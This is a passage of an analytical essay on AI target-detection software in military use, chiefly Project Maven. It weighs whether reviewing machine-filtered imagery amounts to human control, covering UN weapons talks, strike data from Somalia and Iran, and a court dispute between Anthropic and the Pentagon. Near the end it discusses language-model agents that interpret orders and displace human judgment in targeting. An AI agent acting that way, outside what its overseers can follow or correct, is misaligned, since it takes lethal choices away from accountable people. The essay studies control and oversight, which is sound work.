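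*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) is the largest of these independent tests. For up to six months around the 2024 election, 9,386 people used either their normal feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X or one of five alternatives, with changes such as promoting constructive posts or adding news. Together, the alternatives reduced polarization by about 0.03 standard deviations, though only two of the five had a significant effect on their own. They had no detectable effect on well-being, news knowledge, empathy for the other side or support for partisan violence, and people reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. Use fell a little on Facebook and Reddit and rose a little on X.

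Stray and colleagues expect the effects would be larger if a platform adopted such a ranking, partly because their extension did not work on phones. They may be right, but the effects found so far on how people feel about political parties range from none to very small.

A filter's omissions could still be harmful despite these results. Most of the experiments measured feelings about political parties, which people form over years from family, work and television as well as social media. Agenda-setting theory is about priorities, which Gauthier and colleagues did measure. People who switched to the algorithm were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime. An analyst looking for a launcher also has far less other information to fall back on than a voter does, especially if the filter discards the only image of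 it.

### Where the comparison holds

Accounts of Maven such as Pierson's and Probasco's mainly cover speed, doctrine and adoption, while the media studies tested editors, voters and social media users. Any lesson for sensor triage is therefore inferred from a different kind of selection.

The strongest similarity is that material is selected before the reader can judge it. Mr. Gates's readers could disagree with a story on the front page but not with the nine-tenths he rejected. They also couldn't see his criteria. Most people seem not to notice when a feed changes. In the experiment by Piccardi and colleagues, 74 percent of participants said they had noticed no effect on their experience, though that figure includes the control groups, whose feeds were unchanged. Others guessed at changes that had not happened. An analyst is in the same position if a software update raises a threshold without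 notice.

People can question an editor but not a detector, though the answers White got from Mr. Gates were not entirely reliable. Mr. Gates said that the category of a story definitely affected his choice, but White saw no sign that he consciously chose by category. He also claimed to have few prejudices, then volunteered one against "a publicity-seeking minority with headquarters in Rome". A detector is easier to test, partly because developers can give it the same picture twice, once with the netting and once without, and see how the score changes. An editor judging a story a second time would remember the first. There is also a correct answer to whether a launcher is in the picture, while reasonable editors can disagree about what belongs on the front page.

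Buying a second newspaper helps readers less than it seems to if both papers use the same wire service, as the 24 Iowa dailies did. Similarly, a second unit's map is not an independent check on the first if both units use the same vision model.

Analysts have a great advantage over readers because they can sometimes ask for another satellite pass or open the raw video. But they need time and a reason to do it, and the data must still exist. GCHQ's analysts couldn't look outside their index, so analysts of intercepted messages may not have this advantage.

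The two systems also differ in purpose, since a recommender is designed to keep people using the platform and a target detector is designed to find the objects on its list. The difference shrinks if developers retrain the detector on whatever analysts confirm, because it then also learns from its users' reactions. But there is still no commercial reason to select images that hold analysts' attention.

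Another difference is that politicians, companies and activists want to be selected and adapt their messages to whatever the editor or the algorithm favors, while military forces try to keep their targets from being selected, except when they use decoys. Research on feeds is therefore mostly about what algorithms promote, while the main danger in sensor triage is what the software leaves out. The experiment on X did find that the algorithm left out many posts from news organizations, which were 58 percent less common in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one.

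### Remedies from the media

Societies deal with biased editors partly by having several of them. Mr. Gates had three competing agencies to choose from, but when all three sent a story about Cardinal Samuel Stritch criticizing the agencies' reporting on the trial of a Hungarian cardinal, he rejected it each time, twice as propaganda. A second detector would not help either if its flags had to pass through the first one's ranking, or if they went to an analyst who had already made up their mind. Rival filters need separate paths to the commander, or at least to different analysts.

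The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to state the main parameters of their recommender systems in plain language, and the largest platforms must also offer a feed that isn't based on profiling. A military system could similarly show users its label set and thresholds, and let them turn off the ranking. An unranked queue would be a bad default, but using one for an hour a week could be a useful check. Seeing the label set would also help analysts notice that a type of vehicle is missing from it, even without seeing the discarded images.

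The Digital Services Act also lets approved researchers request data from the largest platforms to study risks to society. Without such access, outsiders see only what a platform has already selected. Stray and colleagues' extension could rearrange the top 30 to 50 items that each platform delivered, but it had no access to those the platform had passed over. Piccardi and colleagues did not have access to all of X's posts either, so they took hostile posts from other participants' feeds.

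The law doesn't cover armies, and few armies would give outside academics access to a live targeting system. But a defense ministry could give researchers with security clearances a few months of old imagery and logs, including the discarded tiles. They could rerun the filter with a different threshold or label set and count what changed. If they received only the flags, they couldn't see what the filter had left out, just like the people with the browser extensions.

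## Does reviewing machine-selected material count as human control?

Officials defend Maven by pointing out that a person makes the final decision, as Whitworth did when he placed accountability on the commander. But the commander decides from a map that may not show launchers, ambulances and much else. Whether such a decision counts as control depends on what control requires, which people have debated since 2013, mostly with autonomous weapons in mind.

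### What control has meant

The British campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013, in the debate about weapons that could pick and attack targets on their own. "Meaningful" was meant to rule out control in name only. In a 2016 briefing paper for the group, Heather Roff and Richard Moyes wrote that someone who presses a fire button whenever a computer indicates a target, without understanding the situation, is not really in control. On this view, people must understand and influence a use of force well enough to be responsible for it.

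In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for human control. The first, tracking, requires the whole system, including the people in it, to respond to the moral reasons of those who design and use it and to the relevant facts around it. The second, tracing, requires that investigators can follow any outcome back to at least one person who understood what the system could do and knew that others could hold them responsible for what it did.

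A simple test of tracking is whether the strike depends on the things the commander cares about. Suppose a commander would want to call off a strike on a launcher if an ambulance were parked beside it. If the detector has no ambulance class and nobody opens the image, the strike will go ahead anyway, however conscientious the commander is.

The US Department of Defense has a looser standard. The 2023 version of its Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012, requires weapons to allow commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't define how much is appropriate, and American diplomats have argued that this varies with the weapon and the situation. Software that finds potential targets, points them out and prioritizes them is doing something close to sensor triage. The directive classes a weapon with such software as only semi-autonomous, as long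 as an operator decides which targets to attack. An analyst who picks from a list of flags would meet that standard even if the list were incomplete.

### The UN talks after November 2026

The main international talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which works by consensus. On September 4, 2026, a group of government experts adopted elements for a possible agreement. Aurel Sari's *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) examines the definition of these systems. The definition covers a combination of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

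Maven seems to fall outside this definition, since a user orders each strike. Shabibi thinks so too, according to Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), a summary of his investigation for The Intercept. Sari is less sure about networks. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), an earlier draft, required a "functionally integrated" combination. The experts later dropped those words, so a loose network in which one sensor finds a target, a program checks it and another component fires might now count as a weapon. Sari adds that a sensor or an analysis program might fall under the definition merely because it could send data to an autonomous weapon. Maven's detector would probably be part of the weapon if its detections went straight to a drone that attacked by itself, but it is hard to see how it could be while a person has to order the strike.

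In a United Nations transcript, the chair also says that setting only a category of targets doesn't count as human intervention, so a weapon still meets the definition if the system picks the objects within that category. By that reasoning, writing a label set is not enough to put a person in control.

The requirement for human control has changed between drafts. A November 2024 version would have banned the use of lethal autonomous weapons without "context-appropriate" human control and judgment, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. By January 2026 the draft contained duties to keep control but did not make clear that a lack of control justified a ban. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) criticized this weakness. The group cared more about what the term for control meant than about which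 term the text used.

Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* describes another change that matters more for triage. The chair moved the requirement for this kind of control from the part on existing law to the part on duties specific to autonomous weapons. If existing law already required such control in every attack, the requirement would also apply to a commander using a map of detections, but it doesn't apply there as a special rule for autonomous weapons.

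The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) supported the draft but wanted further restrictions. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) calls for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, and for limiting the others to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. This paper, too, covers only weapons. In other papers since 2019, the ICRC has also argued for preserving human judgment when software only advises.

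On November 21, countries at the UN talks agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Even a treaty based on the September text would probably not cover most triage software. *AI in the Military Domain* (Vestner and Cleobury, 2026) describes newer UN discussions on military AI in general, where decision support may get more attention.

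For now, the most relevant law is the duty to take precautions in attack. Under Article 57 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, anyone who plans or decides on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. (The United States has not ratified the protocol but accepts a duty to take feasible precautions.)

| Standard | Does it cover software that only selects what people see? |
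|---|---|
| Tracking and tracing | Yes, as part of a wider system of people and machines |
| Directive 3000.09 | Only as part of a weapon system, and it permits the practice |
| UN elements of September 2026 | Probably not, if a person orders each strike |
| ICRC working paper of August 2026 | No, weapons only |
| Article 57 on precautions | Yes, because it covers every attack, whatever tools the planners used |

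Separate rules for weapons and decision support make some sense. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Saying "AI"* that an objection to one military system often doesn't apply to another, so critics should name the system they mean. An autonomous weapon removes a human decision, while a filter changes what a person knows when making one, so they call for different objections.

### What a veto cannot do

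Wood and colleagues note that critics of decision-support software worry it weakens people's ability to control military systems "meaningfully". In triage, this worry arises because a reviewer can reject false alarms but can't recover missed detections. Missing information can make an attack on a visible target worse for civilians, even though nobody attacks a target that nobody has seen.

Suppose two launchers threaten the same airfield and the commander has one missile. The triage algorithm gives a score of 0.93 to the launcher beside an apartment block and flags it on the map. It gives 0.48 to the other, which is under netting in an empty wood, and leaves it off. Article 57 also requires an attacker who can choose between targets of similar military value to choose the one likely to endanger civilians least. The commander would have chosen the launcher in the wood but doesn't know there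 was a choice, and the right to reject the flag doesn't help because the flag is correct.

The filter may also discard evidence that a target is civilian. The ICRC is concerned, for example, that an autonomous weapon would strike a bus that had carried soldiers but had since returned to civilian use. An analyst could make the same mistake if the software flagged Monday's image of soldiers boarding the bus and discarded Tuesday's image of children.

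A filter designed to find threats will tend to keep evidence against a target and discard evidence in its favor. In an invented example, half of the vehicles a detector flags are civilian. Full footage of the previous day would show something plainly innocent, such as a family getting in, for 60 percent of the civilian vehicles and none of the military ones. If an analyst watched all of it and saw nothing innocent, the chance that the vehicle was civilian would be 29 percent (0.20/0.70). If the filter passed on only one in ten of the innocent scenes and the analyst saw none, the chance would be 48 percent (0.47/0.97). An analyst who didn't know how much the filter discarded could easily still believe the lower figure.

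A reviewer can do the job properly and still lack control, because someone else decides how much evidence and time the reviewer gets. In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) argue that a mistake shows automation bias only if contrary evidence was within the person's reach. They discuss Lavender, an Israeli system that produced lists of potential targets in Gaza, where analysts reportedly spent only seconds on some approvals. The researchers argue that if the analysts had no time to verify the targets, the resulting killings were due to wrongful use of the system, not automation bias.

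Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, distinguishes software that improves awareness of the battlefield from software that reshapes the decision by suggesting courses of action, and puts Project Maven in the second group. The example of the two launchers shows that this distinction is hard to maintain, because a detector that only put objects on a map still removed the better of the commander's two options.

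### What the critics have to answer

Long before computers, staff condensed piles of reports into short summaries for their generals and left out most of what they read. If control required seeing all the data, nobody would ever have controlled an army. But this doesn't show that whatever reaches commanders is enough for control, since people also blamed commanders who relied on bad staff work.

A good staff can also report things it wasn't told to look for, which a detector with a fixed label set can't. A sergeant who has orders to look for launchers and notices children in the yard will probably mention them, because the sergeant knows what the orders are for. Newer models that work with ordinary language may narrow this gap if they can recognize what matters without a specific request. Human staff, however, also tire, forget and tell their superiors what they want to hear, and they are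 harder to test than a detector.

Some material used to go unseen, such as the footage that, according to CSIS, some drones recorded around the clock during the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. With a filter that finds 60 percent of the targets in such material, people know much more than they did before. The filter may reveal civilians as well as launchers, as Maven's software did when it spotted the shepherd in the old strike video.

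Filtering is easiest to defend when analysts would otherwise have no information, and harder to defend when the army would otherwise not attack. Unwatched footage rarely led to a strike, but an algorithm's flag often starts the process that leads to one. An army can therefore see much more than it used to and also carry out many more attacks on partial evidence. Whether civilians are better off depends on whether the extra knowledge protects them more than the extra attacks harm them.

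### When discarded data is still available

Lawyers can add that the law has never required perfect knowledge. Commanders are judged by what they could reasonably have known at the time. After the Second World War, an American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted the German general Lothar Rendulic of wrongly devastating northern Norway because he had honestly but mistakenly believed that Soviet troops were about to follow him. In the 2003 judgment against the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić, the Yugoslavia tribunal asked what a reasonably well-informed person would have expected, "making reasonable use of the information available".

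Sensor triage makes "available" hard to define. A picture of the yard was unavailable if no sensor took one, but if one sat unopened in an archive, whether it was available depends on how long it would have taken to find. The note that identified one American target as a school already existed, so an investigator could fairly ask why the military missed it.

To check a target before a strike, analysts need to search only the discarded images of that place, not the whole discard pile of a million tiles. If there are ten images per target and each takes a minute to review, checking 1,000 targets takes about 167 hours, or one eight-hour shift for 21 people. That seems feasible for a strike that an army has planned for days, but it may not be for a strike on a launcher that is about to fire. The check could reveal the family or the school bus, but not the other launcher in the wood.

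Images that the software deleted are the hardest case. On the day of the strike nobody could have consulted them, so a commander who knew nothing about the deletion has a good defense. The army as a whole has a weaker one, because it chose the filter. A committee that examined NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the tribunal's prosecutor wrote that a commander must set up an effective system for gathering and evaluating intelligence on targets. An army that discards pictures of civilians because its detector has no class for them arguably hasn't done so. It would be too strict to apply this to every deleted image, since storage and bandwidth are limited. But if an army has never tested what its filter discards, it can hardly show that it did everything feasible. (Whether the filter's designers then share in the control is a separate matter.)

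Reviewing only the flagged images therefore seems too little to count as meaningful control over an attack, at least when there is time to do more. Review comes much closer if the reviewer can also open the unflagged images of the target, knows what the detector can't report, and has the authority to delay the attack.

### The van at Barisha

The 2019 strike near Barisha, Syria, during the raid on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, is a difficult case for both sides. Maven flagged a vehicle that people had missed, which was carrying three friends home from an olive press. Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo died, and Barakat survived. Shabibi adds that the raid was 300 meters away and that most American surveillance was pointed at al-Baghdadi's compound.

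By the standard in Directive 3000.09, people were in control. The software only reported a vehicle, and a commander decided to treat it as a threat. With soldiers on the ground nearby, ignoring an unknown vehicle would also have been risky. If it had carried fighters, the alert might have saved American lives.

The case shows that when a machine flags something people have missed, the detection comes without any history. If soldiers had been following the vehicle, they might have known where it came from. Without that history, the commander may have had little more than its position and a short time to decide. Nothing public suggests that Maven discarded footage of the men at the olive press. The sensors were pointed at the compound, so such footage probably never existed, and the argument about filtered-out evidence of innocence doesn't explain these deaths.

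The argument that data went unseen without filtering doesn't help much either. Without Maven, the Americans might never have noticed the vehicle, and the two men might have lived. The Americans might also have noticed it a minute later, when it was closer to the soldiers and looked more dangerous.

Tracing responsibility for Barisha has been difficult, at least for the public. After the military rejected Barakat's claim, an NPR investigation led the Pentagon to open a second review, but the Pentagon never released the results. Maven's role became known only in 2026, through Manson's book. For seven years, outsiders who wanted to hold someone responsible did not know to ask what the software had shown the commander or how the commander had interpreted it.

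### Civilian deaths in Somalia

One strike can't show whether filtering makes war more or less dangerous for civilians. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) looked for a pattern in Somalia, where Maven reached American special forces at Baledogle airbase in December 2017. Airwars, which records civilian harm, counted alleged American strikes for the two years on either side of that date. Bot Mutiny gives the figures for all but the last row of the table.

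| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

The minimum estimate of civilian deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. At the old rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. So about 35 of the 54 additional deaths reflect more strikes, and 19 reflect more deaths per strike. The share of strikes with civilian casualties rose from 1 in 7 to 1 in 5, or from roughly nine strikes to 31. With numbers this small, that difference in rates could easily be chance.

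Strikes also increased for other reasons. Early in 2017, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Strikes there had required near certainty that the target was present and that civilians would be safe, and the administration loosened those rules. It also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military relied more on private contractors. Space Daily's *Civilian deaths mount as US drone strikes in Somalia escalate* reports that strikes surged in April 2017, eight months before Maven arrived. The period before Maven therefore combines about 16 months under the old rules with eight under the new ones, so the comparison can't separate the software's effect from the policy's.

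The counts also depend on who investigates. The Intercept's *New Data Shows the U.S. Military Is Severely Undercounting Civilian Casualties* (2020) reported that Airwars had found between 71 and 139 civilian deaths in Somalia since 2007, while the US command for Africa admitted to two. The minimum for the four years in the table is now 104, well above the earlier minimum of 71 for 13 years, presumably because Airwars has since added or confirmed deaths. If it found more evidence about recent strikes than older ones, that would exaggerate the increase.

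Maven may still have contributed to the rise in strikes, since its aims included finding more targets and speeding up strikes. According to Bot Mutiny, Manson's book puts the first models' detection accuracy below 30 percent in unfamiliar terrain, and sometimes below 10 percent. But the developers had first trained the models on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia, so the models may have been more accurate there. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known wars, which suggests that the military tolerated more experimentation there.

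The figures don't show that using Maven increased civilian deaths, and they don't support the claim that it made strikes more precise. Palantir's spokesperson implied that claim by telling Shabibi that the technology was critical to protecting civilians. The Pentagon could settle much of this by disclosing which strikes used Maven's detections, but that information remains classified.

### A thousand targets in a day

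In the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, the United States used the Maven Smart System to help strike more than 1,000 targets. CSIS says this was ten times what was possible before the system existed. That averages about one target every 86 seconds, which seems too fast for anyone to think about each one.

The rate alone does not prove that reviews were rushed, because many teams work at once and armies usually prepare the targets for the first day of a war well in advance. The later figure of 13,000 targets in 38 days supports this, since it averages about 340 a day, a third of the opening pace. If two people had spent an hour on each of the first 1,000 targets, the reviews would have taken 2,000 hours, or one eight-hour shift for 250 people, a tiny fraction of the system's users.

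Careful review was therefore possible, but there is no public evidence of how much took place. CSIS writes that the system can speed up decisions without sacrificing rigor or judgment, but gives no error rates to support this. It also writes that the system makes checking the software's labels "quick and straightforward", which could mean that the display is better or that analysts spend less time looking.

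The Pentagon could release more useful numbers than the daily total, such as the median time an analyst spent on each target and how often someone opened unflagged images of the same place. The share of flags that analysts rejected would also help, if testers had measured the detector's precision under similar conditions. Suppose one flag in ten is wrong in tests, but analysts reject only one in 200 during the war. Unless the detector has become much more precise, analysts are approving about 95 false alarms for every 1,000 flags they review.

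## Do the designers of the filter hold the control?

If analysts who review flags have too little control over an attack, perhaps the filter's designers have the rest. They choose the training images, classes, thresholds and ranking rules, and they can spend months on choices that analysts have no time to reconsider.

On this view, control has moved upstream. That could mean any of three things:

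- Designers influence which targets a commander sees.
- Designers are responsible for the foreseeable effects of their choices.
- Designers' judgment can satisfy the requirement of human control over later attacks, even if nobody exercises much judgment at the time.

Designers influence what analysts see. In the tile example, whoever raised the threshold removed 30 targets from the analysts' screens. But a worker who follows bad instructions and labels netted launchers as bushes may affect a strike years later without being responsible for it, because they had no way to foresee it. Someone can also be responsible without having control. An engineer who approves an unsafe bridge is to blame if it collapses, but never controlled the traffic on it. Holding designers responsible doesn't have to relieve the commander, because two people can both be fully to blame for the same mistake. It is harder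 to say whether design can count as control.

### Who makes the choices in Maven

Probasco and CSIS name many of the organizations behind the Maven Smart System. The table combines their accounts with public statements from the Pentagon and NGA. Probasco's interviews ended in February 2024, so some contractors may have changed.

| Choice | Who makes it, as far as is public |
|---|---|
| Goals for each new version | The 18th Airborne Corps, in 90-day cycles |
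| Which companies' models to try | ECS Federal, a contractor, with feedback from soldiers |
| Training images and labels | NGA, partly from its analysts' recorded observations |
| List of classes | Project Maven's team announced the first 38; who decides now is not public |
| Detection thresholds | Not public |
| Testing | MORSE Corporation, a contractor, during development; NGA for accreditation |
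| Map, workflow and ranking of weapons for a strike | Palantir builds the software; who approves the ranking rules is not public |
| Which model to run, and when to switch it off | Soldiers and their units |

Classes and thresholds do the most to determine what the software discards, but the public record contains the least information about them. Soldiers can exert cruder control by switching models off. Operators did this deliberately when they noticed that accuracy had fallen, but they could detect a drop only from errors they could see.

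General Michael Kurilla, who championed the project at the 18th Airborne, judged it by how efficient targeting became rather than by software milestones. This goal let developers change course quickly, but it also rewarded them for handling detected targets faster, even if the system missed many others.

### Judgment before deployment

The best reason to count design as control is that designers have time. A team that sets a threshold can test it on thousands of images, consult lawyers and estimate the consequences of a miss, while an analyst working at the pace army leaders want might have 72 seconds per decision. The team's choice also applies to every tile, and it is the only human judgment made about most of the discarded ones, because no analyst will open them.

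Designers can also build in protection for civilians. They can add an ambulance class, or block a strike request until someone has opened the latest image of the target. Suppose the software in the earlier example of two launchers and one missile listed every alternative scoring above 0.30 whenever a commander selected a target near homes. The commander would then have seen the launcher in the wood and had the choice that Article 57 requires, because a designer had planned for the situation years before.

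The law already relies on some judgment in advance. Article 36 of the same protocol requires states to determine whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. But even when a weapon has passed this review, a commander must still take precautions in each attack, so advance judgment seems to supplement judgment at the time. It is also unclear whether software that only selects images would need such a review.

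But designers don't know the situation in which the filter will be used. Whoever set the threshold at 0.50 could not know that a commander would one day have one missile and two launchers to choose between. Designers can write rules only for the circumstances they foresee. Maven's developers were less remote than this suggests. Probasco's team watched company engineers work beside soldiers in exercises, and some engineers deployed abroad with the unit. But the engineers collected feedback on which features were useful or frustrating, and users wouldn't complain about a missed detection they didn't know about.

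The work is also split among at least 21 companies, and people Probasco's team interviewed put the number as high as 70. The Smart System can also import detections from outside AI systems, according to CSIS. Suppose five teams handle compression, detection, classification, ranking and summaries, and each stage loses 10 percent of the targets that reach it. Every team can truthfully report a sensitivity of 90 percent, but only 59 percent of the targets reach the commander (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59), and nobody decided to lose the rest. A program office could fix this by testing the whole process and deciding whether the result was acceptable.

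Settings also change after delivery. Developers worked in 90-day cycles, and NGA takes 90 days to accredit a model, so a new version could be ready by the time the old one is accredited. A careful decision about last year's model at a threshold of 0.50 is of little use if analysts now run a different model and never get to items that score below 0.71.

Designers can address problems that recur from one strike to the next, such as a filter that has no category for ambulances. They cannot address facts that first arise on the day of a strike, so their judgment seems able to supplement a commander's but not replace it.

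### When the software interprets the order

An ordinary detector at least applies the rules its designers gave it. Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, argues that agents based on language models are different, and that when they combine battlefield data, neither the designer nor the operator exercises the judgment that control requires. (The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it.)

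Such an agent connects a language model to tools such as databases and sensor controls. The model turns an order into a plan, carries out a step, checks the result and continues until it rates the task as complete. Davidovic concedes that it is unclear how far armed forces have adopted such agents. But the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 calls for agents in battle management, and its Defense Innovation Unit has offered a $100 million prize for software that lets people direct autonomous vehicles in plain language. According to CSIS, Maven already has a tool, Agent Studio, that gives users interactive assistants.

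Davidovic identifies four features that make these agents useful and also displace human judgment:

1. Initiative. A conventional system asks for human input at a preset confidence level. An agent can send another sensor instead, or accept lower confidence because tree shade changed the color of a similar vehicle last time.
2. Interpretation. An agent can compare drone video of four vehicles with a patrol's report of a "small convoy" and an intercepted fuel request that doesn't match, and treat the discrepancy as significant.
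3. Goal-directedness. An agent can break an order to maintain air superiority over a sector into smaller tasks, then reorder them when a new radar track appears.
4. Dynamic memory. An agent can raise its threat rating for an area because a similar radar pattern once preceded an ambush.

Such an agent may have no fixed threshold for anyone to choose, because the confidence it accepts can vary from one vehicle to the next. Designers can write a rule about when to consult a person, but the language model interprets that rule too.

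Davidovic argues that humans control an outcome only if human judgment is a key part of what explains and justifies it. The processed data is often the main reason an army strikes one target and not another. If an agent selected and interpreted that data, she argues, neither the commander's intentions nor the developers' can adequately explain the strike. She concludes that, for the foreseeable future, armies cannot justifiably use such agents to combine data or manage battles in lethal operations, though other uses may be compatible with human control.

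Davidovic considers three objections. One is that people exercised judgment when they developed and tested the agent. She agrees that control doesn't require a human decision at every step, but replies that changing sub-goals and memory leave the outcome too far removed from what anyone intended. Another is that people could supervise the agent while it works. She takes this more seriously, but thinks no person could follow so many steps without help from another AI system. The supervisor would then be judging whether the software was performing as expected, not whether a truck was a target.

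The remaining objection Davidovic addresses is close to the Pentagon's defense, that a person makes the final decision. She compares this person to a prosecutor who charges an innocent defendant because a police officer handed over the incriminating evidence but left out a video showing the defendant was elsewhere. Although the prosecutor filed the charges, the officer's selection of evidence explains the mistake.

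The analogy is a good answer to the claim that final approval is enough, but it applies equally to an ordinary detector that discards a picture of children on a bus. The difference is that investigators can rerun the detector on the same picture and trace the omission to a threshold or a missing class. Whether agents are really so much less predictable is partly an empirical question, and Davidovic reports no experiments. Testers could give an agent the same day's data 100 times, each time with a different memory of earlier days. The people who approved the agent could fairly say they knew what they were approving if it reported a hidden launcher 98 times, but not if it reported the launcher only 55 times.

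Agents could also give a commander more control. An agent might search the unflagged images around each target for signs of civilians much faster than people could. It would still select what the commander sees, but from images that people might otherwise never have opened.

Davidovic rejects a ban on these uses as unrealistic, because agents are already spreading through armed forces and industry, but leaves open whether a ban would be right in an ideal world. She proposes four other steps:

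- Stop relying on human judgment as a central safeguard where it has no real effect.
- Develop better tests, including red teaming (deliberate attempts to make the system fail) and trials with people and agents working together.
- Require oversight mechanisms, including parts of the agent's control software that the language model does not interpret.
- Limit how far human judgment can be from the outcome, depending on whether its purpose is safety, responsibility, dignity or stable institutions.

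Enforcing some rules outside the language model looks the most immediately useful. Ordinary code could fix the threshold for launchers or stop the agent from deleting images, however the agent interpreted its orders. The advice to rely less on human judgment is riskier. Davidovic calls nominal human involvement "window-dressing", and she is probably right about some of it, but a government could use her criticism to justify dropping human approval before it has anything better.

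### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Governments also see a vendor's influence over a model as a form of control, as shown by a dispute over Claude, the AI model that powered the Smart System's language features. Claude's developer, Anthropic, prohibited its use for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon demanded terms that allowed any lawful use, Anthropic refused, and in March 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) defends the designation and objects to a vendor that "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology".

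On September 25, 2026, the D.C. Circuit appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarizes the reasoning. The majority held that a company can "manipulate" a product in the law's sense without any bad motive. Anthropic said it had no remote kill switch, but the majority answered that it shapes Claude's behavior whenever it trains a new version. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the law covered deliberate subversion and deception, not a contractor that openly enforces its own terms.

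Anthropic asked the full court on October 13 to rehear the case. As of November 20, the court had not decided whether to do so. Morse (2026) wrote that day in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it probably would. The ruling stands in the meantime. It does not revive a separate designation, made under a narrower law, that a federal court in California set aside on August 27.

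The majority's point about training would also apply to a company that retrains a target detector, although the case was about procurement and did not settle who is responsible for a strike. *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a presidential memo in June barred vendors from disabling, degrading or modifying, without government approval, models that the armed forces depend on. If the government approves every change, it will find it harder to blame the vendor for what a modified model misses.

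### Dividing the control

Commanders could set the most important thresholds. Developers would give them the sensitivity and false-alarm rate at several settings, and commanders would weigh the consequences of a miss against those of a false alarm. In the tile example, a commander would have to sign off on missing 40 of every 100 targets or ask for about 17 more analysts. Nobody can sensibly manage dozens of thresholds in a battle, so commanders might set only those for launchers, people and a few protected objects, within the defense ministry's limits.

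This works only if someone has audited the detector recently enough for the figures to be right. A commander who signs for 40 missed targets but has no way to get more analysts would take the blame without gaining much control. Commanders also can't set a threshold for a class that isn't in the label set, so developers would remain responsible for that set and would have to tell users what it leaves out.

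The label on each map could record the detector's settings and who last changed them. An agent's record would also need to include its orders, the data it consulted and the contents of its memory, or investigators could not reconstruct what it did. In 2022, the Pentagon's inspector general praised the management of Maven's contracts but urged the team to document its processes more thoroughly, Probasco notes. Good records matter even more when developers change the software every few months.

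Analysts also need authority to open the raw feed without asking the people who run the filter. The Smart System can restrict what users see by role or clearance, so someone already decides who can view material that the filter didn't flag. Secrecy justifies some of these restrictions, but each shift could have at least one person with access to all the imagery of a proposed target. That person should open the images directly, because an agent that fetched them would again be selecting the evidence.

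The same person would need the power to hold a strike while they checked. If a launcher was about to fire, the commander could overrule them and go ahead, and the record would show that the commander chose to skip the check.
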